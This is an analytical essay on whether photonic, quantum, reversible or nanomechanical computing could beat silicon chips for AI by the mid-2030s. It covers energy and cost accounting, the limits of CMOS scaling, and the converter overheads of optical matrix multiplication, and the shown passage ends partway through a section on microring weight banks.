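# Could photonic, quantum, reversible or nanomechanical computing outdo silicon for AI by the mid-2030s?

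## What would count as a gain for AI?

Almost all artificial intelligence (AI) runs on silicon chips, which contain billions of microscopic electrical switches called transistors that store and combine ones and zeros. The standard transistor technology is CMOS, or "silicon" for short. For decades manufacturers cut the energy of each switching event by shrinking the transistor, but they have less room to do this as silicon nears physical limits. Meanwhile, demand for electricity keeps rising. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use around 950 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Researchers and companies are therefore trying machines that work on other principles, including photonic, quantum, reversible and nanomechanical computing.

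Photonic computing represents numbers as properties of light, such as brightness. It multiplies them by passing the light through components that dim or shift it by set amounts, and detectors add up the results. Converters turn digital numbers into light at the start and turn the results back into digital numbers at the end.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of two states at once. Its algorithms make wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other, as waves do. It could solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary computer, but it is not expected to speed up computation in general.

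Reversible computing uses only logic operations whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. Engineers pair it with adiabatic switching, which changes a circuit's voltage gradually so that most of the energy returns to the supply instead of turning into heat.

Nanomechanical computing replaces electrical switches with moving parts measured in billionths of a metre, such as beams or rods whose positions represent ones and zeros. An open mechanical contact leaks almost no current, and some designs would in theory give off far less heat per operation than a transistor.

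Conventional logic must release some heat, whatever material it is made from, because it erases bits. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 2.9 zeptojoules (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules). Silicon operates far above the limit, and reversible logic avoids it by erasing nothing.

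None of this makes a better AI machine by itself. Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Silicon*, surveyed neural networks built in light, moving matter, chemicals and other media, and found that no medium was best on every measure. They attribute silicon's dominance mainly to how easy it is to manufacture and program, and to the maturity of everything that supports it. To judge an alternative to silicon, we need to know where the energy and money go in an AI machine.

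### Where the energy goes

A modern AI model is a neural network with billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in large grids. To run the model, a chip repeatedly multiplies lists of input numbers by these grids and adds up the products. This operation, called matrix multiplication, makes up most of the calculation. The chip is usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), which does many simple calculations in parallel. It has matrix units, general arithmetic units for the remaining steps, small on-chip memories, a large main memory beside the chip, and links to other chips.

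In training, the model predicts pieces of text, and the chips calculate how each weight contributed to the errors and adjust the weights. A large model is spread over many chips, which must keep exchanging results. In inference, which means running the finished model, the chip reads the whole prompt in one pass, then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It must go through the weights again for each new token.

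Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, built a model that counts every operation and every byte moved, multiplies each count by the energy used per operation or byte, and adds the power the chip draws regardless of activity. With the energy values below, most of them from published measurements of Nvidia's A100 GPU, the model predicted the measured energy of A100 runs to within 3 to 7% on average. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

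| Activity on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in the matrix units | 0.70 pJ |
| One 16-bit operation in the general units | 12.97 pJ |
| Moving one byte from memory next to the arithmetic | 12.7 pJ |
| Moving one byte from the chip's shared cache | 37.7 pJ |
| Moving one byte from main memory | 104.9 pJ |
| Moving one byte between chips | 64 pJ |

A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so fetching it from main memory costs about 210 pJ. Using it once takes a multiplication and an addition, or 1.4 pJ. For a single user waiting for a single token, then, the fetch costs 150 times as much as the arithmetic. If the chip applies the same weight to 150 tokens while it has it at hand, the two costs are equal. In training, or in reading a long prompt, it may apply the weight to thousands of tokens, and arithmetic pulls well ahead. (The sum leaves out movement within the chip and idle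 power.)

Measurements show both extremes. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured one large 8-bit matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200 GPU and attributed only 17.9% of the energy to moving data, including 3.8% for main memory. The rest includes background power as well as arithmetic. *AMMA* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the step in which a model reads the data it has stored about all the earlier tokens. With one user and a long text, the older H100 used about 5% of its arithmetic capacity but still drew 693 watts, almost its maximum. Idle power accounted for 125 watts and main memory for less than 200. *AMMA* attributes the remaining 370 or so to caches, on-chip wiring and control logic.

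Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI+HW 2035* that moving data now uses more energy than computing on it, which is true of generating text in small batches but not of a big matrix multiplication. Which case matters more depends on the use. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that the token-by-token phase dominates the energy of inference on a single A100. Operators reduce this energy by serving many users together, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. The stored notes can't be shared this way, because each conversation has its own. By Patel and Singh's figures, the notes for one very long conversation (128,000 tokens) with Meta's Llama 3 70B would fill 43 gigabytes, against 140 for the model's weights, so the notes for four such conversations would take more memory than the weights.

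GPUs use only part of the power that an AI system draws. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the power used by a server with two GPUs running a model with 27 billion weights. On programming tasks, the GPUs took 56% of the power and the ordinary processors 24%. Most of the rest went to fans and to losses in converting the supply voltage. This was a single server, and its ordinary processors were unusually powerful for a machine with two GPUs. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, reaches a similar result for large data centres from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. At peak, a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs. Networking and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. The whole facility therefore draws 2.44 times the power of its GPUs, so the GPUs account for 41% of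 the total.

### Operations per watt, and why the figure misleads

Makers of AI chips advertise speed in operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. For efficiency, they use TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so 1 TOPS/W means a trillion operations per joule, or one picojoule per operation. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation in the H100's matrix units, equivalent to 1.9 TOPS/W.

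A whole machine is far less efficient than that. Luo and colleagues' server used about 29.8 joules per token when it solved mathematics problems one at a time. A model with 27 billion weights needs roughly 54 billion operations per token, so each operation used about 550 pJ, which is equivalent to 0.002 TOPS/W. When the same server handled many conversations at once, it used 0.92 joules per token, or about 17 pJ per operation. The GPUs were not H100s, but differences between GPU models can't explain a gap of thirtyfold to a thousandfold. The gap comes from the energy used by memory, idle circuits and the rest of the server.

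Peak speeds similarly overstate how fast chips run in practice. Large training runs have reached between 21% and about 50% of their chips' theoretical maximum speed, according to figures collected in *DTX* (2026).

Numerical precision also complicates comparisons. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Fewer bits mean smaller multipliers and proportionally less data to move, so the same chip achieves more TOPS/W at 4 bits than at 16, but with more rounding error. Patel and Singh describe methods that store weights in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The intermediate values that the network computes are harder to compress, because in models above roughly 6.7 billion weights a few of them are around a hundred times the typical size, and crude 8-bit rounding then seriously reduces accuracy. A fair comparison therefore holds the accuracy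 of the finished model constant. It also counts whole-system energy, which is all the electricity the machine draws for the task, including memory, lasers, converters, control and cooling.

For analog and optical devices, the energy used by converters needs particular scrutiny. *LightCode* (2025) reports that in models of complete photonic systems, signal conversion and memory traffic often use ten times as much energy as the photonic calculation. At that ratio, counting both reduces an optical core's hundredfold energy advantage over silicon arithmetic to about ninefold.

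### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part matters. The reasoning carries over to energy. Let matrix multiplication take a share *f* of the total and become *k* times cheaper. The other work still costs 1 − *f*, the multiplication now costs *f*/*k*, and the whole improves by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

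If multiplication makes up half of the total (*f* = 0.5) and the new device improves it 100-fold (*k* = 100), the denominator is 0.505 and the overall gain is 1.98. Eliminating multiplication's share entirely would raise the gain only to 2. A tenfold gain requires *f* above 0.9, however good the new device is.

Much of the optimism about new hardware depends on a generous estimate of *f*. *LightCode* puts the share of time and energy that large models spend on matrix multiplication above 95%, which would allow a gain of about 17 at *k* = 100. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) suggests that a specialised multiplier might improve energy efficiency a hundredfold, which would require *f* to exceed 0.99. Shares that high make sense only if they include the energy used to fetch the weights. A new multiplier that reads its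 weights from the same memory saves none of that energy, so *f* has to include only the energy use that the new device reduces.

The rest of the server also limits the gain. By Epoch AI's ratios, GPUs draw about 57% of the computing equipment's power, so replacing them with hardware that used no electricity would cut that equipment's total power use by a factor of 2.3. This leaves out cooling, which shrinks along with the heat.

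A better component can change the shares that Amdahl's law treats as fixed, because engineers can rearrange the work around it. Karfakis and colleagues tested this in simulation by doubling the arithmetic speed, the memory speed or the memory capacity of A100 clusters. With the software setup unchanged, no upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy. Re-tuning the setup raised the savings to as much as 31%, which is still far short of a tenfold gain. In that case, faster arithmetic made room for larger batches of users, so each fetch of the weights served more of them. Amdahl's law is therefore a fair first estimate for a device added to an otherwise unchanged machine, but it underestimates the gain when the machine is designed around the device.

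### Money, and when power matters more

Electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. With the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. The model's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation and a 14% year-round overhead for cooling and losses imply an electricity bill of roughly $0.6 billion, or 7% of the yearly cost. More energy-efficient chips would save somewhat more than the cost of the electricity alone, since they also need less cooling and electrical equipment. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the cost per gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $14 billion for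 buildings, land and equipment other than computers.

Cheaper arithmetic would not save much on hardware either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, and the silicon that does the calculating for 13 to 14%. Even if a new technology replaced that silicon for free, about 86% of the component cost would remain.

Energy efficiency is worth more where a company can buy chips but cannot get the power to run them. Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, and The Information has reported waits for gas turbines and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. At a site with a fixed power supply, doubling the work per joule doubles what the site can produce, provided its owner can pay for the extra chips. The gain is then worth whatever customers pay for the additional output,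 which can be far more than the price of the electricity. *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput* (Ding, Antepara and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest supercomputers as increasingly limited by power too. Power can also limit a single chip. Liu and colleagues' B200 ran against its 1,000-watt cap, and when they rewrote the multiplication program to use 5.6% less energy, it finished about 5% sooner despite taking slightly more clock cycles.

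### The standard

To outdo silicon for AI, a technology should be in volume use by about 2036 and do important AI work for at most a tenth of the whole-system energy or cost of silicon from the same year.

The tenfold threshold is a judgement. A newcomer has to recover the cost of new factories and software, and a twofold lead could vanish before it does. Some goals in the field are much higher. Chen and colleagues, a group from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and IBM, set a goal of a thousandfold gain in ten years, but they count better algorithms and better silicon as well as new devices. Software improvements that work equally well on a GPU give a challenger no advantage.

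"AI work that matters" means training or running large models at an accuracy their users accept, including token-by-token generation, where memory is the main constraint. The comparison with same-year silicon rules out the common practice of comparing a prototype's projected performance with that of a GPU already on sale. "Volume use" means data-centre operators buy the machines in quantity.

Plenty of worthwhile technology will fall short of this. A twofold saving would be valuable to an operator waiting for a grid connection, but it counts as a smaller gain. A device may also excel at one job, such as carrying data between chips or simulating molecules, without making AI computation in general cheaper. That counts as a specialised use and needs to be judged separately.

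## How much further can silicon itself go?

A technology that reaches data centres in 2036 will have to compete with that year's silicon chips. How good those chips are will depend on how much engineers can still reduce the energy that chips waste today. Published estimates of the remaining room for improvement range from a factor of two to a factor of several hundred, but they differ less when they include the same quantities.

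### Three ways a chip loses energy

A CMOS circuit represents a 1 as a high voltage and a 0 as a low voltage. Each transistor has a control electrode, the gate, which holds charge like a tiny capacitor. The circuit turns transistors on and off by charging their gates from the power supply and then draining the charge to ground. Each cycle of charging and draining turns *CV*² of energy into heat, where *C* is the capacitance and *V* is the voltage.

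Wires lose energy in the same way, because a wire surrounded by other wires also stores charge. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found that the capacitance of on-chip wiring stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry data from 2007 to 2022. Over that period, transistors shrank and took less energy to switch, while the total length of wire on a chip grew to kilometres. Ho and colleagues think wires now probably account for most of the switching energy.

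The third loss is leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is off. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, a figure typical of older flat designs, the chip would lose 520 watts while idle. In the 2010s manufacturers moved to fin-shaped transistors, whose gates wrap around the current's path and shut the current off more completely. At the leakage Ho and colleagues cite for fin-shaped transistors of roughly the 10-nanometre generation, the same chip would lose about a hundredth of a watt. Fast processors use leakier transistors than these, but switching still uses most of their power.

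### Why the voltage stopped falling

The energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves three quarters of the energy. For decades each generation of smaller transistors also ran at a lower voltage, so chips could become denser and faster without becoming much hotter. *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS*, a paper from IBM's Watson Research Center, dates the failure of this scaling to the 90-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. Clock speeds levelled off soon afterwards, because faster chips would have given off more heat than customers could afford to remove.

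The obstacle to lowering the supply voltage is the thermal motion of electrons. The gate voltage raises or lowers an energy barrier inside the transistor, and a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross it. At room temperature, the current through a transistor that is turning off falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts taken off the gate. Making the transistor smaller does not change that. Lowering the supply by 120 millivolts therefore slows the chip unless the transistors are also made to turn on at a gate voltage 120 millivolts lower, in which case they leak up to a hundred times as much current when off.

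Present chips run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues collected several estimates of how low they could go:

- 0.5 volts is one estimate of the practical minimum: 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current.
- About 0.2 volts is where a 16-bit multiplier uses the least energy. Below that, each calculation takes so long that the extra leakage outweighs the saving.
- 36 millivolts is the theoretical minimum at which a transistor can still switch. It would then pass only four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the gain.

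Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, and lowering it to 0.2 volts would cut it to about a twelfth. But circuits run much more slowly at 0.2 volts, so an operator would need many more chips for the same work. Electricity makes up only around 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre, so few operators would buy the extra chips to save energy.

### The 2023 estimate

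Ho and colleagues combined these losses into an estimate of the best that CMOS could ever do. They left out leakage, which they expect to be negligible in a well-optimised chip, and wrote the energy of one arithmetic operation as

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*².

The first term is the energy per transistor switch (*Q*) times the number of switches (*N*). The second is the energy for charging the wires, which is proportional to the product of their capacitance per unit of length (*C*), their average length (*L*), the number of wires (also *N*, assuming one wire per switch) and the voltage squared.

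To estimate *N*, they started from a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical circuit switch at each step, so they set the lower end of the range at 30. Real processors also need control logic, so they set the upper end at 3,000. They gave every other quantity a range too, then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

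Ho and colleagues converted their 4-bit limit to 16-bit operations because the H100 has no 4-bit mode. The number of steps in schoolbook multiplication grows with the square of the numbers' length, so a 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule. The H100 performed 1.4 × 10¹², which left room for about a 207-fold gain in efficiency. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues gave the range as 50 to 1,000, roughly one standard deviation on each side.

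The estimate covers arithmetic and nearby wiring. It excludes fetching data from separate memory chips and, by definition, reversible, analog and optical circuits.

### How much of that room is left

Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, went into full production in 2026. Nvidia rates it at 35 quadrillion operations per second at 4 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits. (The more prominent figure of 50 quadrillion counts calculations that the chip skips because a weight is zero.) The Nvidia datasheet of June 2026 uses 1,800 watts per GPU for a version with four GPUs on a board. Dividing speed by power, and converting the limit with the square rule, gives the following, in trillions of operations per joule (TOPS/W):

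| Precision | Limit from Ho and colleagues | H100 | Rubin | Room left above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4,700 | none | 19.4 | 240-fold |
| 8-bit | 1,175 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 120-fold |
| 16-bit | 294 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 130-fold |

Silicon has more room to improve at 4 bits than at 8, because Rubin only doubles its speed when it goes from 8 bits to 4, whereas an ideal multiplier would become four times as efficient. At 8 bits, allowing the same factor of five either way, the room for improvement is between 24-fold and 600-fold.

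The table also shows that in the four years between Nvidia's H100 and Rubin, efficiency rose 3.4-fold at 8 bits, or 36% a year, but only 1.6-fold at 16 bits, or 12% a year.

These are peak figures for the chip alone. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2,500 watts per GPU. That would give 7 TOPS/W at 8 bits if all of them could reach full speed within that power. Epoch AI found that for the previous generation, the whole facility drew 2.44 times the power of its GPUs. At that ratio, the figure would be nearer 4.

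### The pessimistic reading

Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing for decades, sees the outlook very differently. His evidence is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, in which chip industry engineers describe the transistors they expect to build. In *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, Frank (2022) pointed out that under the roadmap, the energy efficiency of basic logic improves only about twofold between 2022 and 2037. By then, switching one of the thin silicon sheets inside a transistor would move only about 14 electrons, few enough that random thermal motion begins to threaten reliability.

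*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) gives a wider range of possible gains, from 2 to 12 times, depending on how far designers can lower the voltage. The roadmap has room for enough extra transistors to do 14.6 times as much work per unit of area. In the paper's twofold case, however, using them all would multiply the heat by about eight, and a 700-watt GPU would become a 5,600-watt one.

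Frank now works for Vaire Computing, which is developing reversible chips, so he has a commercial interest in silicon reaching its limits. In *Industry perspective*, Frank and Edwards (2025) repeat the twofold figure while arguing for Vaire's approach, in which a chip recovers most of its switching energy. However, Frank had already reached the same conclusion while at Sandia National Laboratories, and the numbers come from the industry itself.

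Frank's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. In *Nanocomputing Technology Requirements*, Frank (2005) suggested that leakage might keep transistors from using less than about 5 attojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules) per switch, and that the industry would reach that level in four to eight years. According to his later slides, it got there around 2022, about a decade late, and the roadmap projects that the energy per switch will fall by another half.

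The roadmap's projection that voltage will fall only to 0.6 volts by 2037 may be too conservative. Lammers reports in *Semiconductor Digest* that transistors made with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, already work particularly well below 0.6 volts.

### Why the two estimates differ

Both sides use the same physics. The table below applies Ho and colleagues' formula for charging a wire to the values of present chips, the roadmap's values for 2037, and the midpoints of the ranges they assumed for the limit.

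| | Present chips | Roadmap, 2037 | Midpoints for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 2 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Wire length per transistor (nanometres) | 240 | 190 | 49 |
| Voltage (volts) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Energy per wire (attojoules) | 24 | 14 | 0.18 |
| Gain over present chips | 1 | 1.7 | about 130 |

The formula behind the optimistic estimate gives a gain of 1.7 with the roadmap's values, close to Frank's factor of two. The optimistic estimate's much larger gain requires wires a fifth as long, with a third of the capacitance, at about a third of the voltage. Nobody has a manufacturing plan for any of these changes. Ho and colleagues estimated what physics might eventually allow, without giving a date, while Frank describes what the industry expects to make by 2037.

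He also counts only the energy of a logic gate, and a chip can improve in other ways. Frank and Edwards compared two supercomputers that each led the world ranking, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Frontier did about 42,000 times as much calculation per joule. Better transistors account for a factor of about 200, and better architecture, meaning the arrangement of the circuits and the machine around them, accounts for a further factor of 208. If architecture kept improving at that rate, calculation per joule would rise eightfold per decade, even with no improvement in the gates.

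Silicon probably can't keep improving for long. Ho and colleagues estimated that the H100 contains about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need. A perfectly specialised chip might recover most of that overhead, but specialisation could gain nothing more after that. Multiplying the tenfold overhead by 12, Frank and Edwards's upper figure for the gates, gives 120, the same as the room for improvement over Rubin at 8 bits. The exact match is luck, but the two camps' estimates are much closer than "twofold" and "two-hundredfold" suggest.

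Lower precision has been the other big source of gains, and it is nearly exhausted. Rubin performs almost nine times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 16. In *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, a talk at a US National Science Foundation workshop, Gopalakrishnan said that little room remains below 4 bits except in special cases. He also expects limited or no improvement in density, cost, speed or energy from transistors below the 2-nanometre generation. He is chief technology officer of EnCharge AI, which makes a competing analog chip.

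### Two larger numbers

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from the think tank Forethought, estimates that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the present paradigm and about six if technology approaches the Landauer limit. The lower figure is taken from Ho and colleagues, so it adds no independent support for their estimate. The higher figure is based on the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, which the note rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today.

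Ordinary silicon could not get near that. A conventional multiplier erases far more than 10 bits because it overwrites the results of all its internal steps, and each switch needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy to work reliably. The six orders of magnitude are best read as the ceiling for a future device that still erases its inputs. Davidson and colleagues call their note rough and say they are less confident in it than in their other work.

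Chen and colleagues aim to make AI a thousand times more efficient within ten years. They predict a hundredfold gain within five years with high confidence, and the remaining tenfold with moderate confidence. They divide the total into a factor of 10 from better algorithms and models, 20 from silicon and 5 from the wider system. A rival machine could also run most of the better algorithms, so it would have to match the factor of 100 that comes from silicon and the wider system.

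Even that overstates the progress in chips, because the silicon share includes gains from keeping them busier. Chen and colleagues say that deployed systems often run at 5 to 20% of capacity, and they want at least 60%. Going from 20 to 60% would triple the hardware's output but not its output per joule, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones. Chen and colleagues offer the split as a possible route and do not derive it from transistor data. Gopalakrishnan, a co-author of the paper, has doubts about silicon below 2 nanometres that are hard to reconcile with a factor of 20 unless much of the gain comes from outside the transistor.

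### What chips gain each year

Measured energy efficiency has improved faster than the roadmap alone would suggest. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every two years at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. Rubin fits that trend only at lower precision.

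Performance per dollar has improved faster. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The measure multiplies operations by their length in bits, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49% a year.

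Buyers may benefit less from the next step, from Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Rubin. In *GTC 2026 recap*, a blog post on Nvidia's annual conference, Lockwood (2026) argued that Nvidia sets prices by what its chips are worth to customers. He guessed from a chart of expected revenue that Rubin might cost close to five times as much per watt as Blackwell. If that is right, Nvidia will keep most of the financial benefit of Rubin's greater efficiency.

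Peak arithmetic speeds don't capture all of the progress. Rubin has four times the 4-bit training speed of Nvidia's B200 and draws 1,800 watts, compared with the B200's cap of 1,000, so its arithmetic is about 2.2 times as efficient. Yet Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a Blackwell one. That is the best case, for one model served at a particular speed, but faster memory and faster links between chips help text generation more than arithmetic ratings show. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

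Nvidia has announced products only as far as 2028. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will put 144 GPU packages in one rack, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* reports that optical links between GPUs are due a year later. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* lists stacked processor dies, custom memory and TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process as the main changes in Feynman, the 2028 generation. Only the new process improves the transistors, while stacking and custom memory mainly shorten the distance data travels.

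### Silicon in 2036

At 40% a year, chips would become 29 times as efficient in ten years, leaving only about a fourfold gain of the 120-fold room at 8 bits. If the true limit is at the low end of the range, 24-fold, silicon would reach it around 2036. A 30-fold gain is therefore a reasonable upper case. A lower case assumes that gates improve twofold, as in the roadmap, and that everything else (architecture, stacking, memory, cooling) adds a factor of 2.5, well below its historical pace, for a total gain of 5-fold. The geometric mean of the two cases is about 12-fold, or 28% a year.

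These cases are rough judgements about whole-system energy for AI work at constant accuracy. They show how quickly a lead over today's chips would shrink:

| Silicon's gain, 2026 to 2036 | Value in 2036 of a rival 10 times as efficient as 2026 silicon | Gain over 2026 silicon needed for a tenfold lead in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | twice as efficient as silicon | 50-fold |
| 12-fold | slightly less efficient than silicon | 120-fold |
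| 30-fold | a third as efficient as silicon | 300-fold |

If a prototype that outperforms a 2026 GPU tenfold reaches the market in 2036 without further improvement, it will therefore be at most twice as good as the silicon available then. To meet the tenfold standard, a new technology has to aim for 50 to 300 times the whole-system efficiency of present machines. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to speed up chip research, which would push silicon's gains towards the upper estimate but could also help its rivals.

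The range for cost is wider. If the trend of 49% a year continued, a dollar would buy 54 times as much performance in 2036 as it does today. The slower progress before mid-2024 and Lockwood's warning about Rubin suggest the gain could be much smaller, perhaps as little as fivefold. A machine that computes at a tenth of silicon's cost today could then cost anywhere from half as much as silicon to five times as much.

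Established chipmakers can also cut prices without any technical progress. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025, partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A newcomer's chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's but still more expensive than the ones Google builds for itself, and Nvidia could respond by cutting its margin.

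## Can light multiply matrices more cheaply than transistors?

Light can perform a multiplication as it passes through a chip, and sending it through takes very little energy. Photonic computing is therefore a natural candidate for the 50- to 300-fold gain that a rival would need for a tenfold lead over silicon in 2036. But AI's data starts and ends as digital numbers in electronic memory, and converting numbers to light and back takes far more energy than multiplying them. An optical chip can outdo silicon only if it performs a great many multiplications for each conversion.

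### From numbers to light and back

A layer of a neural network multiplies *N* input numbers by an *N* × *N* grid of weights. Each of the *N* outputs is the sum of *N* products. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, traced how a photonic chip would do this:

1. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input, an 8-bit number, into a voltage pulse.
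2. A modulator, which works like a very fast dimmer, uses the voltage to set the brightness of a laser beam.
3. An optical circuit shares the beam among the *N* outputs and dims each share according to a weight. If the beam has a brightness of 0.5 and the weight lets 30% of it through, a brightness of 0.15 comes out, which is the product.
4. All the light for one output falls on a photodetector, whose current is proportional to the total. This does the addition.
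5. An amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the voltage into an 8-bit number.

Brightness can't be negative, but weights and inputs often are. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann's design therefore gives each output two detectors and subtracts one current from the other. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes designs that split each weight and input into positive and negative parts. This turns one multiplication into four and increases the hardware and energy needed two- to fourfold.

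### The case for light

Electrical signals cross a chip at about a fifth of the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in a silicon waveguide, a narrow strip that guides it along the chip, travels at about two fifths. This difference in speed is not the reason to compute with light, as McMahon explains in *The physics of optical computing* (2023).

Light scales better with distance than electrical signals do. A long thin wire has resistance and stores charge, so its delay grows faster than its length, while a waveguide's delay grows only in proportion to its length. Light crosses a centimetre-sized chip in under 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues think an optical circuit could multiply a vector by a whole matrix in less than a nanosecond, compared with 127 nanoseconds for IBM's Hermes, an electronic analog chip. Good silicon nitride waveguides lose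 only about 1.4% of the light per centimetre.

Beams of different wavelengths can also share a waveguide with little interference, so one circuit can process several sets of numbers at once. McMahon puts the total bandwidth of optics at about 100,000 times that of electronics, though converters and modulators can use only a small part of it.

The optical core's main energy advantage is that it is passive. A digital chip uses energy for each of the *N*² multiplications, whereas an optical chip uses most of its energy to convert *N* inputs and *N* outputs. With the component values that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume, the two converters and the amplifier for one input and one output use about 38 picojoules per step at a billion samples per second. At 10 billion, they use about 20 picojoules per step, because the amplifier draws the same power at any speed. This hardware supports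 2*N* operations per step. The table shows the efficiency this would allow if lasers, weights and memory used no energy.

| Width of the optical core (*N*) | TOPS/W at 1 billion samples per second | TOPS/W at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 530 | 1,000 |

Nvidia's Rubin GPU achieves 9.7 TOPS/W at 8 bits. Counting only the energy used by its electronics, an optical core would have to be 100 to 200 numbers wide to match that, and 5,000 to 9,000 wide to be 50 times more efficient. *LightMat-HP* (2026) reports a similar effect of size in a combined photonic and electronic system, whose efficiency rose 32-fold as the matrix grew from 16 × 16 to 1,024 × 1,024 because the fixed energy overhead of the converters, control logic and laser was spread over more work. Even at the largest size, the system reached only 0.04 TOPS/W.

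A big matrix helps less if the optical core is small. A matrix 10,000 numbers wide must go through a 100-wide core in 100 slices, and the converters must then digitise 100 partial results for every output. Detectors can add some of these partial results themselves by collecting charge from many successive pulses before a converter reads them, as described in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018).

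### What limits the width of the core

Microring weight banks use tiny circular waveguides beside a straight one. A ring draws light out of the straight waveguide only if the wavelength fits a whole number of times around the loop. Heating the ring slightly shifts which wavelength fits, which changes how much light the ring takes and so sets the weight. Each input has its own wavelength, and each output has a bank of *N* rings.

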